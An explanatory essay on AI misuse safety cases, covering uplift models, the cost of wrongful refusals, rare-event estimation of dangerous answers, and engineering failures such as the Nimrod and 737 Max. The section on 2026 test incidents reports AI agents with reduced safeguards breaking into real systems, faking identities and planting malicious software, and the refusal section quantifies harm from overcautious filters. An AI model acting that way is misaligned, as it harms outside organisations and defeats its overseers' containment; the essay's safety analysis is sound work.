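The full case contains ten claims that each need their own evidence, and the argument works only if all ten are true. If a reviewer is 95% confident of each claim and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer's confidence in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the worst case, which conservative Bayesian inference would use, no two claims could be false together and confidence falls to 50%. Murray and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to put numbers on safety cases, and warn that simple methods of combining claims often assume independence without good reason. A false claim would leave the assistant's safety unproven, though it would not make the assistant dangerous.

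### The uplift model

To estimate the harm an assistant adds, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts that novices make each year, D the damage if one succeeds, and P the average chance that an attempt succeeds. People who keep trying for longer have a better chance, so P is an average over people who give up at different times:

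P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how common it is to spend time t on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R without the assistant.

The model represents safeguards as lost time. If they use up two of the three months that someone is willing to spend, that person's chance of success is the same as it would be after one month with an unguarded assistant. The red team's results determine how much time to subtract.

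The next table works through an invented example with 100 attempts a year, 10,000 deaths if one succeeds, and safeguards that use up two-thirds of everyone's time. The example uses Clymer and colleagues' assumption that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

| Time spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
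| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 2 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 3 months | 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 12 months | 10% | 10 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
| Average | | 1.4 in 100,000 | 15 in 100,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | | 14 | 150 | 28 |

The assistant adds 136 expected deaths a year without the safeguard and 14 with it. If the developer's limit is 20, the developer can release the assistant only with the safeguard.

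That settles whether to release the assistant, but not whether the safeguards do more good than harm. Their benefit is the 150 deaths a year expected without them minus the 28 expected with them, or 122 deaths a year. This calculation doesn't use the 14 deaths expected without any AI, so people who disagree about that figure can still agree about the safeguards. It does depend on the number of attempts and the damage from each success, which are both largely experts' guesses.

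Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed completely. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to use the assistant's help. A developer that responded within a month would therefore be quick enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few days, and they leave that problem open.

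### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial has tested part of what the experts have to guess. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

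Those percentages represent about four people and five people. Their ratio is 0.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so a tenfold effect from these models is unlikely, but a doubling is still possible. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely.

If that figure applied to the invented example, an unguarded assistant would raise expected deaths from 14 to about 20 a year. The safeguards could then avert at most six deaths a year, instead of 136. But AI models have become far more capable since mid-2025, and finishing a set of laboratory tasks is not the same as carrying out an attack. The trial is better evidence about the baseline, since a few novices completed such work with the internet alone.

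### Adding the harm that refusals do

Clymer and colleagues' safety case examines in detail how safeguards can fail to prevent harm, but it leaves out harm that the safeguards themselves cause, and its uplift model has no term for it. They do warn that overcautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden AI companies, but that burden falls on developers, not users.

A doctor may need to know about a poison that a patient has swallowed, or a hospital's security team may need to understand a flaw that attackers are using. If the assistant refuses, they may find the answer elsewhere within a minute, or they may not find it in time. The missing term is

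N × r × h

where N is the number of harmless queries a year, r the share that the safeguards wrongly refuse, and h the average loss from each refusal. The net benefit of the safeguards is then the harm they avert minus this product.

Two Anthropic papers give an idea of r. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. Most of these refusals were probably mistakes, since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

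Suppose people send the assistant in the example a billion harmless queries a day. If the safeguards wrongly refuse 0.38% of them, that is about 1.4 billion refusals a year, and the safeguards do net harm if more than one refusal in 11 million leads to a death. If they refuse 0.05%, that is about 180 million refusals a year, and they do net harm if more than one in 1.5 million leads to a death. If AI help makes success only 1.4 times as likely, as in the trial, safeguards with the 0.38% refusal rate do net harm if even one refusal in 250 million leads to a death.

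Most refusals surely do no lasting damage, but a refusal rate does not show how many do. By the rule of three, the developer would have to follow up about 34 million refused users and find no deaths to show that fewer than one in 11 million is fatal. The developer could learn more by asking people in hospitals and security teams what happened after a refusal, because that is probably where the serious cases are.

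Clymer and colleagues want every uncertain number in the uplift model to err on the side of overstating the danger of misuse, but this can also overstate the benefit of the safeguards. If a developer doubles its estimate of the number of misuse attempts as a precaution, the estimated benefit of the safeguards also doubles, and they appear to justify twice as much harm from refusals.

### One model in two versions

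On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Giving some organisations approved access to an unguarded assistant could remove much of the harm from refusals without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. If the organisations that qualify suffer 80% of the harm from wrongful refusals, and half of them obtain access, that harm falls by 40%. But the wrong person might also obtain access. Suppose there are 100 attempts to cause harm each year, and an attempt causes 1.5 deaths on average with an unguarded assistant and 0.28 with a guarded one. If one of those attempts came from someone with approved access, expected deaths would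 rise by about 1.2 a year.

The two versions need separate safety cases, because the case for Mythos depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and the case for Fable depends on its filters. An ordinary doctor with a poisoned patient probably doesn't work for a biomedical research organisation, so would still be using Fable.

### Estimating how often a rare answer appears

The developer also has to know how often a guarded model still gives a dangerous answer. If 1,000 test queries produce none, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million such queries a day could still produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. Researchers have proposed three ways to do better without running millions of tests.

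*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a larger set. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing a dangerous answer. That probability can often be measured even when no such answer appears, because the model assigns a probability to any given text. The paper extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries using extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record.

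Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth riskiest has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a dangerous answer and the riskiest has a 10⁻⁴ chance. From the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a 1 in 460 chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about −1.8, or 1 in 60.

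Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by using test samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were far larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The sets were up to a thousand times the size of the test samples, whereas people send popular models billions of queries a day.

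Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead measure the risk of each query more cheaply. They make an altered copy of the model that gives dangerous answers far more often, collect answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as only 1/2,000 of an answer. With 100 such answers in 500 attempts, the estimate for the original is

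(100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000) = 10⁻⁴

Asking the original model 500 times would have produced no dangerous answer at all about 95% of the time.

On five small models that anyone can download, the method gave much the same results as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed how misleading a single answer can be. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside reviewer may not be able to use it. It also relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering.

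The third method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, five steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance give a combined chance of 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each conversation by how closely it resembles known failures, keeps the closest tenth, generates more like those, and repeats until it reaches actual failures. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of failure. For a 1-in-100,000 event, this takes about 100,000 samples, while ordinary sampling needs about ten million for similar precision.

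The researchers' estimates for dangerous answers differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but they are less precise than this suggests because the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The events were also rare only because the researchers multiplied the attack success rates in their data, which ranged from 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of hostile users, such as 1 in 1,000.

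Wang and colleagues also proved that, with 95% confidence, the method's estimate is at most 20 times the true value. A safety case needs a guarantee that the estimate is not far too low, which their proof does not provide.

### When tomorrow's queries differ

All three methods assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, and note that real attackers may adapt to the model. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the same harmful questions, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a new style of attack, its error was about 42% until they recalibrated it with examples of that style.

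Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk in a set of held-out queries. But they made that set by randomly splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, so most questions had rewordings on both sides of the split. This is a much easier test than predicting the worst risk in what users will ask next year.

Even if queries stay the same, a developer has to know how common each kind is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 97.8% of harmful test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by how often people raise each subject gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) relied mainly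 or only on pass rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

A developer can partly make up for these weaknesses by repeating the estimate on real queries after release. Jones and colleagues suggest using the riskiest query seen so far as an ongoing warning, and Clymer and colleagues have their red team continue for as long as the assistant is in use. Both plans depend on the developer noticing a change in time to respond.

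### How AI agents got out of their tests

To calculate the uplift of an unguarded model, someone has to test one. In 2026 several such tests did harm outside the laboratory.

On 21 July OpenAI said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities, and the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* that the models were looking for a solution to the test problem. They found and combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's security team noticed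 unusual activity, and Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system. Each had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. The environment was in fact connected to the internet, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

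Anthropic said these models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring it adds before release. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and told the organisations on 27 July.

The third set of incidents had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the company's Mythos 5 model internet access, again without cybersecurity safeguards. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations". OpenAI disclosed two more escapes around the same time. Constantin's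 *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) describes incidents including an agent that faked identities to plant malicious software and another that broke into a real website.

Safety testing therefore caused harm, although none of these accounts describes an injury. Tests are safeguards too, so these were failures of commission. Anthropic's count comes to about one affected run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to the danger. Many of the runs may have had no working connection, which would make the rate higher among those that did. All three incidents also stemmed from the same mistake, so they are not independent, and correcting it may prevent most repeats.

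OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the intrusion. If so, the incident is stronger evidence that testing unguarded models is dangerous than that the products are. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and they might have detected the intrusion without stopping it. The report's planned remedies include tighter network protection, stronger confinement of running models and closer monitoring of their reasoning. These would let developers keep testing unguarded models with less risk to others.

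The incidents also weaken two claims in the example safety case. Clymer and colleagues dismiss some kinds of misbehaviour partly because their assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. The intrusions were not on that scale, but the agents carried them out without anyone directing each step. The safety case also allows the developer a month to respond, which would have been far too slow for an intrusion that took a weekend.

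### The Nimrod and the case for doubting safety cases

A safety case can also make people overconfident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the preceding years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

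The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% were "unclassified". QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, supported the work anyway.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. An AI developer is at least as prone to this bias, because it usually writes its safety case when it has already paid for a model and wants to release it.

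Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to draw attention to what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system, because long reports from contractors are easy to sign without reading. Under Lee and colleagues' proposal, developers would write each case, a government body or accredited outsider would check it, and a registry would keep each approved version for oversight organisations to consult.

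*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) recommends treating every safety claim as false until it survives serious attempts to refute it. In a pilot sample of ten AI safety papers, nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an outside reviewer is not enough unless the reviewer carries out the review and can refuse to approve the result.

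Supporters of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's open hazards were at least written down, so anyone who read the documents could have asked about them. A written model also lets readers notice a missing term, such as the harm from refusals, but someone needs a reason to look for it. In the example case, testers earn a bonus for getting dangerous answers out of the assistant, but nobody earns anything for finding a doctor it wrongly refused.

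## Whether safeguards fail independently of the danger

Engineers who model an accident step by step multiply the probabilities of the steps. Sceptics object that protections tend to fail together, often in the same conditions that create the danger. If the sceptics are right, an engineer can estimate the probability of each step correctly and still greatly underestimate the probability of the accident.

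Suppose two protections each fail on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). If a tenth of each one's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail on about one demand in 10,000 (0.1 × 10⁻³). Making each protection ten times more reliable would cut joint failures a hundredfold if the protections failed independently, but only tenfold if a tenth of their failures were still shared.

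A single safeguard has the same problem if it shares a cause with the danger. Suppose a sensor fails 0.1% of the time, but only in icing, which makes up 1% of flying hours. It therefore fails 10% of the time in icing. If the danger also arises only in icing, the sensor misses one dangerous event in ten, not one in 1,000. Tests in ordinary weather would therefore overstate e, the share of feared events that the safeguard averts. The Germanwings cockpit door was an extreme case, because the person who created the danger also controlled the lock.

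### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Designers who run several versions of a program side by side hope that teams working separately will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had clarified after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked program.

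Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Other students, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

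Students wrote the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the result may not hold for professionals or larger programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had also made several of the common mistakes, but they accepted that the result might not apply to other problems.

The count of joint failures may also overstate the danger in some systems. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong answers. A computer that compared their answers would detect the disagreement. This is more useful for a railway signal, which can turn red when the programs disagree, than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

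### Demands that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that doesn't require the programmers to have copied each other. Some demands are simply harder than others. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of demand x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, the chance that both fail is

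E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. The term (E[θ])² is the answer an engineer gets by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, so that answer is too low unless every demand is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, a tenth of possible programs would fail on each of them, and no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of demands, or one in 10,000. As in the opening example, this is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent, even though the two teams worked separately. When one program fails, the demand must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

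Teams can do better by working in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has θB, the chance that both programs fail is

E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the demands that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, two programs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The table continues the example, with 1% of demands hard for each method.

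| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% (what chance alone would produce) | 1 in 1 million |
| None | 0 |

Removing half the overlap only halves the joint failures. To reach one in a million, the designers have to remove 99% of it.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that engineers can rarely use these formulas to predict the reliability of a new system, because measuring θ for even a single demand would require many separately written programs for the same task.

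A partial solution is to pair the software with simple hardware whose weaknesses engineers understand. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* shows that engineers can then calculate an upper bound on how often both fail, even if they don't know which demands are hard for the software. In the simplest case, if the software fails on one demand in 1,000 and the hardware fails at most one time in 50 even on the worst kind of demand, both fail on at most one demand in 50,000. The earlier bound on a monitored system avoids the problem by instead using the chance that the monitor has any fault at all. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extends that approach to a backup that may have faults but almost never fails.

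### How much a second program helps

Majority voting among programs can make failures much rarer even when the programs don't fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used Knight and Leveson's data to calculate how often three programs would fail if they decided by majority vote. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a group of three on about 37, which is 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one test in a million.

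Reliability also varied widely around the average. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a company that buys three programs can't assume it has one of the good groups. In another experiment, this time with professional programmers, adding a second program prevented about 70% of the failures the main one would have caused.

It is less clear whether the benefit survives as programs improve. The software engineer Les Hatton argued that it grows, so that three ordinary programs voting together would fail less often than one excellent one. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose as high as 92-fold, though by then very few failures were left to count.

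A different experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor failures, suggested the opposite. In the conditions where single programs were most reliable, they failed on 38 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on 18 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on at most about four in a billion. If testing removes the mistakes that only one team makes and leaves the ones that every team makes, the most reliable programs may benefit least from being combined with others. This matters for safeguards against very rare events because they need to be extremely reliable.

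Aircraft makers disagree about whether to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Airbus does this for the flight controls of several airliners, and when Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the evidence, there were no known catastrophic failures caused by that software. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited their contact with the engineers who set the requirements, and that contact protects against mistakes that every team would otherwise share.

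A second copy of the same program can also be a safeguard if it runs in slightly different conditions. On fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, a second copy of the same software kept the system going through 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only when the machine was in a particular state. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that AI models have made it cheap enough to write many versions of a program that people are again experimenting with using them together. Versions written by the same model may well share its mistakes.

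### MCAS on the 737 Max

The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners show how one fault can both create a danger and weaken the protection against it. The aircraft's LEAP-1B engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. They tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). According to the FAA (2022), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft was close to a stall or manoeuvring sharply. Airliners rarely fly in these conditions.

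Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When it detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, a failure of commission.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" hazard should be rare and might add to the crew's work or make the aircraft harder to control. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about three seconds. A more serious rating would have required a more rigorous analysis of what could trigger MCAS by mistake.

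NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate a sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. A real fault would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew in flight would therefore have had more problems to handle than the pilots in the simulator.

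On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 Max read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The crew landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches.

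The same aircraft took off the next day with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until shortly before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the column. Flight data suggest they later turned the power back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

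Pilots failed to save two of the three flights. Three flights are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%), and crews may have recovered from other false activations that nobody reported. But even 9% would be far too high for a protection that Boeing's hazard rating relied on. If a sensor falsely triggered MCAS once in a million flights and pilots failed to recover in one case in 1,000, there would be one crash in a billion flights. With a 9% failure rate, there would be one in 11 million.

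Boeing had also analysed failures in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It treated the two faults as independent and concluded that the combination was extremely improbable. That may have been right, but one false reading was enough to trigger MCAS.

The benefit of MCAS is harder to estimate, because the rule it satisfied was about how heavy the control column felt. The two crashes killed 346 people in less than two years of service. To offset those deaths, MCAS would have had to prevent about two other airliner crashes in the same period.

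The revised MCAS compares its two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once for each period of high angle of attack, and never so far that pilots can't overcome it with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes false activations much rarer, but it would not help if ice or a maintenance error caused both to give the same false reading. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser would still protect the aircraft in that case, because it does not depend on the sensors being right.

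### When people feel protected

People can also weaken a safeguard by taking more risks because they have it, as Scott Sagan argued about the managers who approved the *Challenger* launch. If a safeguard removes a share e of the risk and people respond by multiplying the risk they take by k, the remaining risk is k × (1 − e) times the original. A safeguard that halves the risk has no net benefit if people take twice as much risk, while one that removes 90% still helps unless they take at least ten times as much.

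Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, found strong evidence that drivers take more risks when they have a safeguard. They studied a fleet of Munich taxis in which some had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and the others were the same model without them. Over three years, the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lane less well.

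Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, tested whether drivers took more risks after Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory in 1982. Belt use rose from less than a fifth of drivers to about three-quarters. Before and after the law, they measured speed, the distance between cars, and behaviour at yellow lights and when turning across traffic, both in Newfoundland and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Newfoundland's drivers did not drive more dangerously after the law.

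One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers can use better brakes to go faster, while a seat belt does nothing until they crash. If so, people are most likely to adapt to safeguards they notice and can use. The extra risk they take may also fall on someone else. If a belt halves a driver's risk of dying in a crash and the driver then crashes 20% more often, the driver's overall risk of death falls by 40%, but the risk to pedestrians rises by 20%.

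### Testing protections together

The share of failures that two protections have in common depends on how people build and use them, so neither side can settle the question for every safeguard. Engineers can start with a common-cause analysis, in which they list everything the protections share, such as power supplies, sensors, maintenance staff and assumptions in the specification. They then ask what would happen if each one failed. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration disabled all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of any one of them.

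Such an analysis has to work both backward from a failure to its causes and forward from each fault to its effects. A fault tree, which works backward, can miss a fault with several effects, while working forward can miss a combination of faults. After the 737 Max crashes, an advisory board reviewed how Boeing used each kind of analysis to check the other, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

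Engineers can measure how often one protection fails when another does by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching how the whole system responds. If the first protection fails 30 times and the second works every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the second fails in less than about 10% of such cases. A protection that fails once in 1,000 uses would take about 30,000 uses to fail 30 times naturally, but engineers can inject 30 faults in a few days.

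Injected faults have to resemble real ones, and engineers have to inject the cause of a failure, not only its effect. Boeing's testers moved the stabiliser directly in the simulator, so they saw only how pilots handled that movement. Feeding in a false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker and other alerts. Fault injection is less useful for finding mistakes that two programs share, because engineers can inject only the faults they think of.

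Tests also have to take place in the conditions where the danger arises. In the icing example, 3,000 tests in clear air would never reveal the sensor's weakness, but 30 tests in icing would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. For the revised MCAS, Boeing and the FAA ran simulator tests with pilots from American and foreign airlines, chosen to represent the crews who would fly the aircraft. The FAA concluded that no failure of the revised system required exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots. These tests were much more realistic than the original ones, although pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews.

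## Whether past estimates of very rare failures proved right

Sceptics also doubt very low estimates of the chance of failure. Engineers can allow for every shared cause on their list and still get a figure that is far too low, because the accident happens in a way nobody listed. The records of the Space Shuttle and nuclear power stations are long enough to compare old forecasts with what happened.

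### Two Shuttles lost in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, before the *Challenger* accident, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In 135 flights, NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

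The table compares these figures with two other forecasts listed in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

| Forecast | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
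| NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

Two losses in 135 flights give a 95% interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the chance of loss per flight. This range includes both of the last two forecasts, but the managers' figure was too low by a factor of at least 180 and doesn't seem to have come from a calculation. Feynman quotes NASA's written argument that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people.

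NASA later estimated the risk of the early shuttle flights with a detailed model that used everything it had learned in 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. A newspaper account of the study, quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), gives slightly different figures: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end.

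The risk of flying the Shuttle hardly changed over the first 25 flights, then fell sharply after each accident, as NASA learned what to fix. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle in flight.

The reconstruction may overstate the risk. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to it, in which the risk on flight number x is 0.13 × e^(−0.018x). Over 135 flights, that curve gives about 6.5 expected losses and only about a 4% chance of two or fewer. Two flights were lost, so either NASA was lucky or people who know how the accidents happened tend to overestimate how likely they were.

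Benjamin and colleagues took the same model and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents, which indicates how well a careful calculation would have done at the time. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the reconstructed risk was about five times what this reduced model gave. If the true risk was 1 in 10, a detailed study would therefore have put it at about 1 in 50, a serious error but far smaller than the managers'.

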